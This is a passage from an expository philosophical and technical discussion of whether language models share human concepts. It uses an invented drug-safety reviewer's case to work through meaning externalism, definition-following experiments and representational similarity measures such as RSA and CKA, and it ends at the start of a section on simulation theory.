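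Chalmers also describes a variant, the "subscript gambit", which replaces the disputed word with a new term for each meaning. The reviewer could define "serious-1" by the regulator's list of outcomes and "serious-2" by intensity, and ask the model for both labels. The regulator's definition also includes other "medically important" events, and she and the model may understand "important" differently, so she may need to clarify that word too.

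The independence principle doesn't forbid any of this, because she is finding out which question the model answered, not using her own verdict on a report to show that the model is wrong. Calling the errors verbal doesn't make them harmless. Chalmers notes that words sometimes matter in their own right, as they do in law, and a drug company's reporting duties depend on what the regulator means by "serious".

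### Meaning from history and community

The invented case assumes that the model means "severe" when it outputs "serious". Externalists about meaning might deny this, because they hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how the speaker's community uses it. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets drew the same conclusions about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids each community had applied it to. Putnam adds that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", because they defer to experts who can.

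Tyler Burge made a similar point in 1979 about a man who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so the doctor corrects him, and he accepts the correction. Burge concludes that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along, not a true belief about some broader ailment of his own. If his community had also used the word for pains in the thigh, he would have had a different belief, even if everything inside him had been the same.

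If the reviewer's model relates to the medical community as Burge's patient does, its word "serious" has the same meaning as the regulator's. Its 80 labels are then false and contradict what the reviewer says. Chalmers allows for such cases by imagining that both parties to the squirrel dispute defer to their community's meaning of "go round", so that one asserts exactly what the other denies. He still counts the dispute as verbal in his broad sense, because it arises from a disagreement about what the phrase means. So the reviewer can run the test before anyone has settled what the model's words refer to. Whether or not the model shares the regulator's meaning, the 80 mismatches are no evidence that it misjudged the patients' conditions.

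Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can borrow meanings from a community. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so he refers to Peano despite having almost no true information about him. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. Luke differs from the ants because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. A model's training text has the same kind of history, so the model's lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a model's words refer.

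Critics reply that the borrower needs the right intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, required the borrower to intend to defer to other users of the word. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Putnam presupposed something similar, and whether language models can meet the condition remains controversial. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open, but warn against asking more of a model than of a child, who can refer to things without any clear idea of a speech community.

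Mandelkern and Linzen grant that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, since its training text comes from all of them, and that this could leave its references indeterminate. The reviewer's model learned "serious" from regulators and from everyone else. Its training doesn't determine which meaning applies to a particular label, so she may have to specify the meaning in her instructions.

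### Meaning from inference

Other theories identify a word's meaning with its inferential role, the pattern of inferences people make to and from it. On such a theory, someone has the regulatory concept if they infer that an event was serious from the patient's hospitalisation, but not from the event's intensity alone. The model in the invented case does the reverse, so it has a different concept. This suggests that the machine means the same thing as we do only if its inferences match ours.

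The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), that people can share a concept while rejecting any given inference that uses it. He imagines Peter, a fluent English speaker with unusual opinions, who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen", even though it seems that anyone who understands the sentence must accept it. Peter thinks that "every" implies that there is at least one thing of the kind, and a conspiracy theory has convinced him that there are no foxes. In a real case, the logician Vann McGee published counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and nobody supposes that he doesn't understand "if".

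If Williamson is right, the reviewer can't require a model to accept any particular inference in order to share her concept. A model might have the regulatory concept and still, for some odd reason, deny that hospital admission makes an event serious. A perfect match wouldn't guarantee a shared concept either, since the people of Earth and Twin Earth drew the same inferences about different liquids. Matching roles are therefore better treated as evidence of a shared concept than as part of its definition. The evidence can still be strong. Peter's rejection depends on a belief about foxes that he could state and defend, while the model's 80 mismatches exactly follow the rule for another common word.

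Williamson's point also complicates the test for verbal disputes. Chalmers reports that Williamson suggests some substantive disputes in logic arise from disagreement about what "not" means. Chalmers replies that such a dispute is clearly verbal only if both sides allow that the word could have either meaning. Both sides can easily allow this for "serious", because nobody doubts that it has both a regulatory and an ordinary meaning.

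### Five positions on language models

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate by asking whether a model has inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and whether it has referential semantics, which concerns relations between words and the world. He finds five positions in the literature:

- Language models have neither, only patterns in the order of words.
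- They have inferential semantics but their words don't refer.
- They have both, and their words refer because the structure of their internal representations resembles the structure of the world.
- They have both, and their words refer because the models belong to a chain of communication. This is where he places Mandelkern and Linzen.
- All of them have inferential semantics, but only chatbots trained on human feedback can refer.

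Søgaard defends a sixth view, on which models and chatbots have both, and both internal structure and external history help to fix what their words refer to. He challenges the view that favours chatbots by supposing that a model already converses so well that the extra training changes none of its parameters. That view would then imply that only one of two identical systems understood language. He challenges relying on history alone by describing two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One has associated doors with slamming and the other with Benny. They learned from the same text, so an account based only on history can't explain why the first seems to understand the sentence better.

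The Benny example resembles the invented case, in which the model often produces the right label from the wrong feature. An account based only on history would ignore that feature, which is what the reviewer most needs to know. The rest of the debate matters less to her, because every position but the first grants that models have inferential semantics, and that is enough for her to test what follows from "serious" as the model uses it. Søgaard doubts that many people really hold the first position, because a model without any inferential semantics would need to have memorised all its inferences, and most models are too small for that.

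### Agreement and alien contents

To work out what a stranger's sentences mean, I need to know what she believes, but to learn what she believes, I have to understand her sentences. Donald Davidson concluded in 1974 that "the only possibility at the start is to assume general agreement on beliefs". Denson applies this passage to language models in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*. I can revise the assumption later, but I can recognise a particular mistake only if we already agree about much else.

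The reviewer relies on such a background of agreement. She and the model agree about who died, who went to hospital and how long the symptoms lasted, so if they disagree only about what counts as "serious", it looks like they use the word differently. If the model's other answers had also seemed wrong, she could not have told whether it was misusing "serious" or producing noise. Davidson requires less than the inferential theory does, since two speakers can agree broadly and still disagree about any single inference. But he was describing speakers who believe that certain sentences are true. Denson accepts that we don't normally credit models with beliefs, but argues that we can still interpret their output because it concerns the world we share.

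Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, think interpretation might fail altogether. A system could produce English sentences whose contents English can't express. They imagine feeding medical records, weather data, crime reports and traffic logs into a program to find out why lifespans in a town are falling. The program identifies a crucial factor that cuts across "disease", "violence" and every other category we have. Davidson's method might not yield a translation for it. If the system has no beliefs or desires, the method might not even apply.

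They suggest two ways of coping. "Bridging" means finding a content of ours that can do a similar job, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. "Integration" means learning the alien category and adding it to our language. Stipulating that "gloobish" means "whatever the system detects when its red light flashes" isn't enough, because we still wouldn't know what the system detects.

Alien content would also defeat the method of elimination. If no sentence in our vocabulary can state the remaining disagreement, the test will classify a substantive disagreement as verbal. Chalmers allows this exception for languages that lack the necessary words. He thinks such cases are rare in English, but he was considering disputes between people. In the invented case, the reviewer can look at how the errors are distributed. All 80 occur where only one of the words "serious" and "severe" applies,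 so a familiar word explains them completely. If they were scattered across all four groups and no description fitted them, she would have to consider random error, or a category nobody has a word for.

### Supplying the definition

A quicker check is to put the regulator's definition in the instructions and run the reports again. If the 80 errors were purely verbal, the score should rise from 120 to 200, and the labels that were already correct should stay the same.

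Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran an experiment of this kind. They asked language models multiple-choice questions whose answers depended on a term's special meaning, with and without the definition. One question involved a contract that used "Trademarks" only for the names on an attached list, and asked whether the distributor had to report the misuse of a similar name that wasn't on it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

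Common words with new meanings caused the most errors. In a test using a vocabulary that the researchers made up for a trading desk and a restaurant group, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44 per cent of questions wrong for these words, compared with 25 per cent for invented words and 15 per cent for words used as usual. A redefined word such as "serious" can still suggest its everyday meaning, which an invented word doesn't have.

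Repeating a question did not reliably reveal these errors. Wu and Xiao asked DeepSeek V4 Flash 761 questions, then sampled ten more answers to each. On 93 of the 229 questions it had got wrong, all ten repeated the same wrong answer. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. The reviewer could therefore ask her model ten times about a patient in hospital with a mild reaction, get "not serious" every time, and still not discover that it is applying the wrong meaning.

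Supplying the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. When the model wrote its own explanation of the term first, it reached only 71 per cent, because the explanation corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 right ones wrong. The researchers had just made up the meanings, so the model could not have learned them. The regulatory meaning of "serious" is public, so the reviewer's model might explain it correctly, but she can avoid the risk by pasting in the official text.

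The definition removed only about half the errors on the contract questions. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, which a language model had drafted. When two models checked 20 of the questions against the sources, both agreed with the key on only 13. The reviewer, too, should examine any errors that remain after the definition is supplied before she counts them against the model's judgment.

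### Reciting a definition and applying it

With a human trainee, the reviewer might ask what "serious" means. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this usually works for people. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short set of questions, which the paper calls a "keystone", can therefore rule out every human misunderstanding, because anyone who agrees with the correct interpretation on the keystone agrees with it on every example. For many concepts, a correct definition serves as the keystone.

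The inference fails for a system that can misunderstand in ways that people don't. Such a system could match *f*\* on the keystone but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding". In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to follow it when completing a poem, and then correctly said that its words didn't rhyme.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they were asked to produce an example of the concept and to edit one, and they failed 40 per cent of the tasks of each kind. They were also wrong about 27 per cent of the time when deciding whether something was an example. The paper reports this as a failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance.

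The models tested belong to the generation of GPT-4o, which newer systems have overtaken. Mancoridis and colleagues also rely on examples, not a measured human score, to show that people who understood the concepts would not make the same mistakes, which leaves some doubt about the harder tasks, such as spotting psychological biases in posts from an online forum. But the percentages don't affect the logical point that reciting the regulator's definition is good evidence that a trainee will apply it, and much weaker evidence that a model will.

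Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested more directly whether models apply the definitions they are given, by attaching definitions to the wrong labels. If the instructions give "march" the definition of "rally", a model that applies the definitions should label rallies "march". On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the reassigned definitions in about 11 per cent of cases and kept to the original labels in about 56 per cent. In most of the remaining cases it did neither. Further training on labelled examples improved the ordinary accuracy of two small models, but it made them keep to the original labels more often in every comparison and usually made them no better at following the definitions.

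More encouragingly, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, and that performance drops sharply when researchers swap them. The drop alone doesn't show that the models adopted the new definitions, since the swap may only have confused them. Model size may explain part of the conflict between findings. Wu and Xiao tested models on 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word. GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0 per cent of the time and OpenAI's larger GPT-6-astra 99.8 per cent, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 63.0 per cent.

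The reviewer can adapt the swapping method. On 120 of the invented reports, the regulatory and the ordinary meaning give the same label, so only the other 80 can show which one the model applies. She could write practice reports like those 80, with facts that leave no doubt about the right label, and give them to the model twice, first with instructions that define "serious" by the regulator's list of outcomes and then with instructions that define it as "intense". A model that applies the definitions will reverse its label on every report, while one that relies on its associations with the word will keep many of its labels.

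A model that passes may still misapply a definition in real reports, because other text can interfere with it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) found that stating a new meaning for a word strongly changed how a model continued a text, but that one later sentence could preserve, weaken or reverse the effect. In a safety report, that sentence might be a hospitalised patient's remark that it was "nothing serious".

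## Measuring how alike two sets of concepts are

A model may apply a word as instructed, switching its labels when the definition changes, and still relate events to each other differently from the reviewer. For instance, it might group a severe headache with a hospital admission when she would group it with a rash. Two agents are conceptually similar to the extent that they sort things and relate concepts to one another in the same way. People can rarely write down everything that connects their concepts, so researchers usually use geometry to measure this similarity.

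### Concepts as regions in a space

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors set out the best-known geometric model in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). A conceptual space has a dimension for each quality by which we compare things. Colour has three: hue, saturation and brightness. Each shade is a point, and the closer two points are, the more similar the shades. In the simplest case, the distance between points x and y is

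d(x, y) = √(w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)²),

where the weights w reflect how much each dimension matters at the time. Someone sorting tomatoes by ripeness gives most weight to hue, and someone packing them gives more to size.

A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts occupy convex regions, which means that if two points belong to the region, so does everything between them. If two shades are both red, any shade between them is red too. He connects this with prototypes, the most typical examples of a concept. If people assign every point to the nearest prototype, using the distance above, the space always divides into convex regions. A child could then learn "red" from a few good examples, without anyone showing her where red ends.

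Not every useful concept is convex. For example, an event might count as serious if it passes a threshold on either of two dimensions, danger to life and lasting disability. An event with just enough danger and no disability is then serious, as is one with just enough disability and no danger, but an event halfway between them falls below both thresholds. The regulatory concept of "serious" is therefore not convex in this space. "Severe", in the sense of intensity above a certain level, is convex, which may make it easier to learn from examples than "serious".

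Language models also place words in a space, but nobody chose its dimensions. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains, earlier programs learned a vector (a list of numbers) for each word by predicting which words occurred near it. "Age" ended up close to "epoch" and far from "coffee", and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. These programs gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant a riverbank or a business, but newer models adjust each vector to the surrounding text. According to Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, GPT-3's vectors have over ten thousand dimensions and are transformed by about a hundred layers of processing. The word "serious" therefore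 has a different vector in each report and at each layer.

A model's vectors don't form a conceptual space in Gärdenfors's sense. A single dimension may not stand for any quality a person could name. Each vector is a point, with no region or prototype marked around it. The researcher also has to choose which layer to read and how to measure distance, whereas distances in Gärdenfors's theory are meant to reflect how similar things seem to the person.

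### Networks with different dimensions

Philosophers argued about comparing such spaces well before language models existed. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of brain activity, with one dimension for each neuron's level of activity. On this theory, known as state-space semantics, two people have similar concepts if those concepts have similar positions in their respective spaces.

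Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that a position in a space means nothing until someone has said what the dimensions are. Two spaces can share a position only if they have the same dimensions, and no two brains have exactly the same neurons. Churchland couldn't simply say that a dimension of my brain and a dimension of yours stand for the same quality, because his theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning. Artificial networks raise the same problem. A network with three internal units has a three-dimensional space and one with ten has a ten-dimensional space, and there is no common measure of the distance between a point in one and a point in the other.

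In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell got round this by measuring distances only *within* each network. They trained small networks to classify colour samples, varying how they coded the samples and how many internal units the networks had. For each network, they recorded the internal activity that each sample produced and measured the distance between every pair of these states. Each pair of samples has one distance, however many dimensions the network has, so the distances from two networks can be correlated, just as distances between towns can be compared across maps with different grids. The correlations were high even between networks with different codings or different numbers of units.

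Later work on neural networks relies on the same idea. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies networks that predict the effects of actions. It cites evidence that coordinates differ between models, while the distances between points within each model stay consistent.

The method answers the objection about dimensions, but it works only if we know which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other. We can match them using the shared samples, for example by pairing the two networks' responses to the same patch of red. Fodor and Lepore could reply that this matching relies on a fact from outside the two spaces, namely what the states are responses to. If so, we can use the geometry to measure how alike two sets of concepts are only after we have established in some other way what each point is about.

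### Comparing two sets of distances

Neuroscientists developed a general version of the technique, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brains with each other and with computer models. It has five steps:

1. Choose some items and present the same ones to both systems.
2. Record each system's response to each item, such as a network's vector, a pattern of brain activity or a person's ratings.
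3. Within each system, measure the distance between the responses to every pair of items. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs.
4. Correlate the two lists of distances, usually by rank, so that only their order matters.
5. Shuffle which item goes with which and repeat the calculation many times, to find out what score chance would produce.

In the invented case, the reviewer compares her concepts with the model's using four items: death, hospital admission, severe headache and mild rash. She ranks the six pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The model's ranks come from the distances between its vectors for the four phrases.

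| Pair | Reviewer's rank | Model's rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death and admission | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Death and headache | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Death and rash | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Admission and headache | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Admission and rash | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Headache and rash | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 10. For six pairs without ties, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 10)/(6 × 35), or 0.71. A correlation of 1 would mean the pairs are in the same order in both sets, and 0 would mean the orders have no relationship. There are 24 ways to match four items with four, and only the correct one scores as high as 0.71, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

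But the model puts severe headache nearer to hospital admission than to rash, while the reviewer puts it nearer to rash. Suppose they both classify events by the nearest prototype, as in Gärdenfors's theory, with hospital admission as the prototype of a serious event and mild rash as the prototype of one that isn't. The model would then classify the headache as serious and the reviewer would not. So there can be a fairly high correlation between the two even when they disagree about whether an event is serious, which is the question the reviewer wants answered.

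Other measures compare different features of the two spaces. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the dot products between items' vectors, which are larger when the vectors are long and point the same way. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the formula

CKA = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖).

Here A and B are the two systems' tables of dot products, centred so that every row and column averages zero. The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator scales it so that identical tables score 1. CKA is therefore the cosine between the two tables, treated as vectors. Rotating either space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change the score. Stretching some distances more than others can lower it, even if the order of the distances stays the same.

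To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, a researcher finds each item's k nearest neighbours in both spaces, works out the share that appear in both, and averages that share over all the items. The sizes of the distances don't affect the score. In the invented case, with k = 1, death, admission and rash each have the same nearest neighbour in the reviewer's space and the model's, but headache does not, so the score is 0.75.

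A fourth approach is to fit a mapping from one space to the other and check whether it sends new items to the right places. In a variant called model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. If the combined network performs well, the two original networks had compatible representations where they were joined.

### Whether models converge

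Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind all the data. They give three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also cite evidence that networks are becoming more like the brain. If they are right, a person and a machine might develop similar concepts just because both learned about the same world.

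For an idealised world, they support the hypothesis with a mathematical argument. The world consists of separate events, and every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from observations picked at random. Training then pushes the dot product of two observations' vectors towards

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant. This quantity, the pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance would produce. Since pictures and captions match events one to one, the probabilities are the same for both, so a network trained on pictures and another trained on captions end up with the same dot products. Real captions leave things out, however, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly apply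 to such cases. They do find that which colours occur together in images, and which colour words occur together in text, lead to roughly the same arrangement of colours, and that it resembles human perception.

Huh and colleagues rely mainly on statistical evidence. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many of each picture's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its caption. Better language models had more neighbours in common with the vision models, but the highest average overlap was only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance for the 1,024 pairs they used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

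Part of the apparent trend may come from how researchers calculate the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated vectors, and that this score rises with the number of dimensions per item. Larger models have more dimensions, so they can seem more alike for that reason alone. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. That means four comparisons for two models with two layers each, but 16,384 for two models with 128 layers each, so deeper models have more chances to score high by luck.

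Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures and captions and repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They then counted only similarity above a threshold rarely exceeded by chance. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are becoming more alike in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are.

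Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt even this more modest claim in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing is closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. However, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the researchers widened the neighbourhood to one per cent of the collection, which suggests that the two kinds of model agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100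 to 250 words. Recent language models also did not continue the trend when the researchers ranked them by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

Shi and colleagues argue that the critics may also be misreading their measures. If k stays at ten while the collection grows, the ten nearest neighbours lie closer, so at least part of the collapse comes from comparing the models at a finer scale. The correction for picking the best layer can itself create a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a rising trend (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from properties of the individual models. When they used a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend in CKA kept its direction. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

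According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the measures that Gröger and colleagues contrast differ both in whether they use close neighbours or the whole layout and in whether they compare relations or distances. The paper tries to separate these two differences by linking all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and comparing the trees. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two such trees shared were between nearest neighbours, so the tree added little new information.

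None of these papers tests medical concepts, but the difference between broad and fine agreement matters to the reviewer. Any competent model will distinguish adverse events from recipes, so she needs to know which adverse events it treats as similar to each other.

### Translating without paired examples

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger form of the hypothesis with text encoders, programs that turn a passage into a vector. If two encoders arrange passages in the same pattern, a network should be able to learn to translate between their spaces without seeing the same passage in both. The researchers took a million passages for one encoder and a different million for the other. They trained one network to convert vectors from each space into a shared one and out again, and a second network to tell the converted vectors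 from genuine ones. Training rewarded translations that the second network misclassified as genuine, that preserved the distances between passages, and that came back close to their starting point when reversed.

The method worked very well on passages like those in training. Before translation, vectors from the encoder Granite were no closer to their matches from the encoder GTR than expected by chance. After translation, the closest of 8,192 candidates was the correct match 99 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that independently trained encoders can share a detailed structure, although both had learned from text and for similar purposes.

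Patient records were often harder to match. In translations from GTR to another encoder, E5, the average cosine similarity to the correct vector was 0.83 for the ordinary questions and 0.82 for the medical records, but the share of passages correctly matched fell from 84 per cent to one per cent. Medical records presumably lie so close together in these spaces that a translation can land near the right one and still be closer to hundreds of others. GTE and Stella did match perfectly on the records, but they had also matched perfectly on the ordinary questions without any translation. Jha and colleagues trained the translators on questions people typed into a search engine, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar text rather than differences between the encoders. Even so, an average similarity of 0.82 is almost no guide to whether two systems can distinguish patients' records.

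### Comparing people with models

Psychologists often study similarity by asking people which of three things is the odd one out. For the dataset behind *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), online workers saw photographs of three objects from a list of 1,854 and picked the one least like the others. The third object affects how alike the other two seem. Tomato and milk belong together as food if the third is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

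In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du et al. (2024) collected 4.7 million judgments of this kind from language models and extracted 66 dimensions from the judgments. The news agency Xinhua (2025) reports that the dimensions correlated strongly with activity in parts of the human brain that respond to particular categories. Models that process images as well as text made choices more like people's. Because the dimensions come from judgments of similarity, they are closer to Gärdenfors's dimensions than a network's own coordinates are.

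Other researchers look inside the model. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examines the representation a model forms while predicting the word that fits a description. The paper concludes that predicting language alone is enough to produce human-like conceptual representations.

That conclusion seems too general, because the match is much weaker for concepts that depend on the senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. The models came close to people except on sensory and motor features. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with additional training on images. This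 training also seemed to improve its ratings of touch and of how easily people can picture a word's meaning.

The gap depends partly on whether one compares a model's answers or its internal states. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared two models' ratings with human ones and found a fairly strong match on most dimensions but a much weaker one on the sensory dimensions. It then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many simpler features, and found features that tracked each dimension, including the sensory ones. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. A model may therefore have more information about the senses than its ratings show. But selecting the best match from many features raises these correlations, as selecting the best layer does.

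A developer can also train a model directly on human ratings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) describes training that adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the difference between its estimated ratings and human ones. The researchers then used RSA to check whether the model had become more like people. If such training works, a model can match our ratings of how things smell or feel without having smelled or felt anything.

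A good match in these studies shouldn't reassure the reviewer much. Xu and colleagues' human data include a survey of 829 people, and an average of ordinary speakers probably puts "serious" close to "severe", two terms she has been trained to separate. A model that matched the average perfectly could therefore be further from her than one that matched it badly. Two of her four items, pain and itching, are also sensory, and models have resembled people least on sensory concepts.

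### Items, layers and measures

Any similarity score depends on the researcher's choices. In the invented case, if the reviewer leaves out the mild rash and ranks the three remaining pairs again, the correlation rises from 0.71 to 1, because the test no longer includes whether a severe headache is more like a rash or a hospital admission. If she leaves out death instead, the correlation falls to 0.5, because the easy agreement that death and hospital admission go together no longer raises it. Neither her concepts nor the model's have changed in either case. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes a related point about networks: a representation depends on the data a researcher feeds in as well as on the trained model, so properties of the models alone are unlikely to explain a similarity score completely.

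A model with a hundred layers has a hundred sets of vectors for the same four phrases. If the reviewer tests every layer and reports the best result, she needs the kind of correction that Gröger and colleagues propose. Alternatively, she can choose one layer in advance. She also has to choose a measure, and the same ranks have already given 0.71 on one and 0.75 on another. She can't compare these numbers directly, and there is no absolute standard for how high a score has to be, because similarity between representations has no "ground-truth scale", as Gröger and colleagues acknowledge.

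Koepke and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to compare each score with the highest one could reasonably expect. On a large set of photographs, RSA scores between vision and language models were only 51 to 58 per cent of those between vision models. For CKA, which depends more on broad categories, the figure was 83 to 92 per cent. The reviewer could set a similar benchmark by asking a human colleague to rank the same six pairs. If his ranks also correlate with hers at about 0.7, the model is as close to her as he is, at least on these items. She should still look at the pairs one by one, because he might agree with her about the headache and differ about something less important.

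### Newman's objection

In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that science reveals only the structure of the physical world, the pattern of relations among things and not what the things are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman replied the next year that this would tell us almost nothing. Given enough objects, one can always define relations that arrange them in any pattern one likes. To say that some relations among them have a certain structure is therefore to say little more than how many objects there are. (This differs from Nelson Goodman's complaint that any two things are alike in some respect.)

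Applied to concepts, the objection is that a shared structure is easy to find if one may pick the relations or the pairing afterwards. RSA avoids the simplest version of this objection because the researcher fixes the distance measure in advance and the items determine the pairing. In the invented case, no other pairing gives a correlation as high as 0.71, but one that reverses the order of severity gives 0.66. It pairs the reviewer's "death" with the model's "mild rash", her "hospital admission" with its "severe headache", and vice versa. Someone who had only the two sets of distances, without labels, would have little reason to prefer the sensible pairing to the reversed one.

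A fitted mapping can more easily make two unrelated sets of concepts look alike. Suppose the reviewer's model assigns each of her 200 reports a vector with ten thousand numbers. Unless one of the vectors is a linear combination of the others, some linear mapping will carry all 200 exactly onto any 200 points, even random ones. A perfect fit on those reports would therefore be no evidence that the two spaces have anything in common. To find out, she would have to test the mapping on reports she had not used to fit it. This is why Jha and colleagues' success on new passages and their failure on many patient records are both informative.

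Even if a structure passes this test, it may still be unclear what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that without a better account of what fixes content, the convergence hypothesis may count a spurious correlation as genuine representation. It refers to the disjunction problem, which is the difficulty of telling whether an internal state that responds to two kinds of thing represents one of them or either. For example, a state that responds to events that are serious and severe might represent "serious", "severe" or "serious or severe", and the distances among such events can't show which. Ruyant makes a similar point about maps. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to find her way around Brussels is misusing it, however well some of the streets correspond, because what a map represents also depends on how people are supposed to use it. *The Concept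 of Representation in ML* recommends examining what a representation does as the system carries out its tasks, since two systems can have matching internal structures and still behave differently.

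## Whether shared concepts make behaviour predictable

One reason to care whether a machine's concepts resemble ours is that the resemblance seems to make its behaviour predictable. If an agent sorts the world as I do, I should be able to predict its answers by asking what I would say. The reviewer in the invented case can't see next year's labels, but if the model relates hospital admissions, headaches and rashes to one another as she does, she might expect it to label each new report as she would. Philosophers have described two ways people predict one another's behaviour, which make different assumptions about the agent.

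### Using oneself as the model

According to simulation theory, we predict other people by using our own minds as models of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides what move she would then make, and predicts that the opponent will make it. The rival "theory-theory" holds that she applies tacit general knowledge about minds, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. Similarly, an engineer can predict how an aeroplane will fly in bad weather either by building a model and testing it or by calculating the answer from aerodynamic theory.

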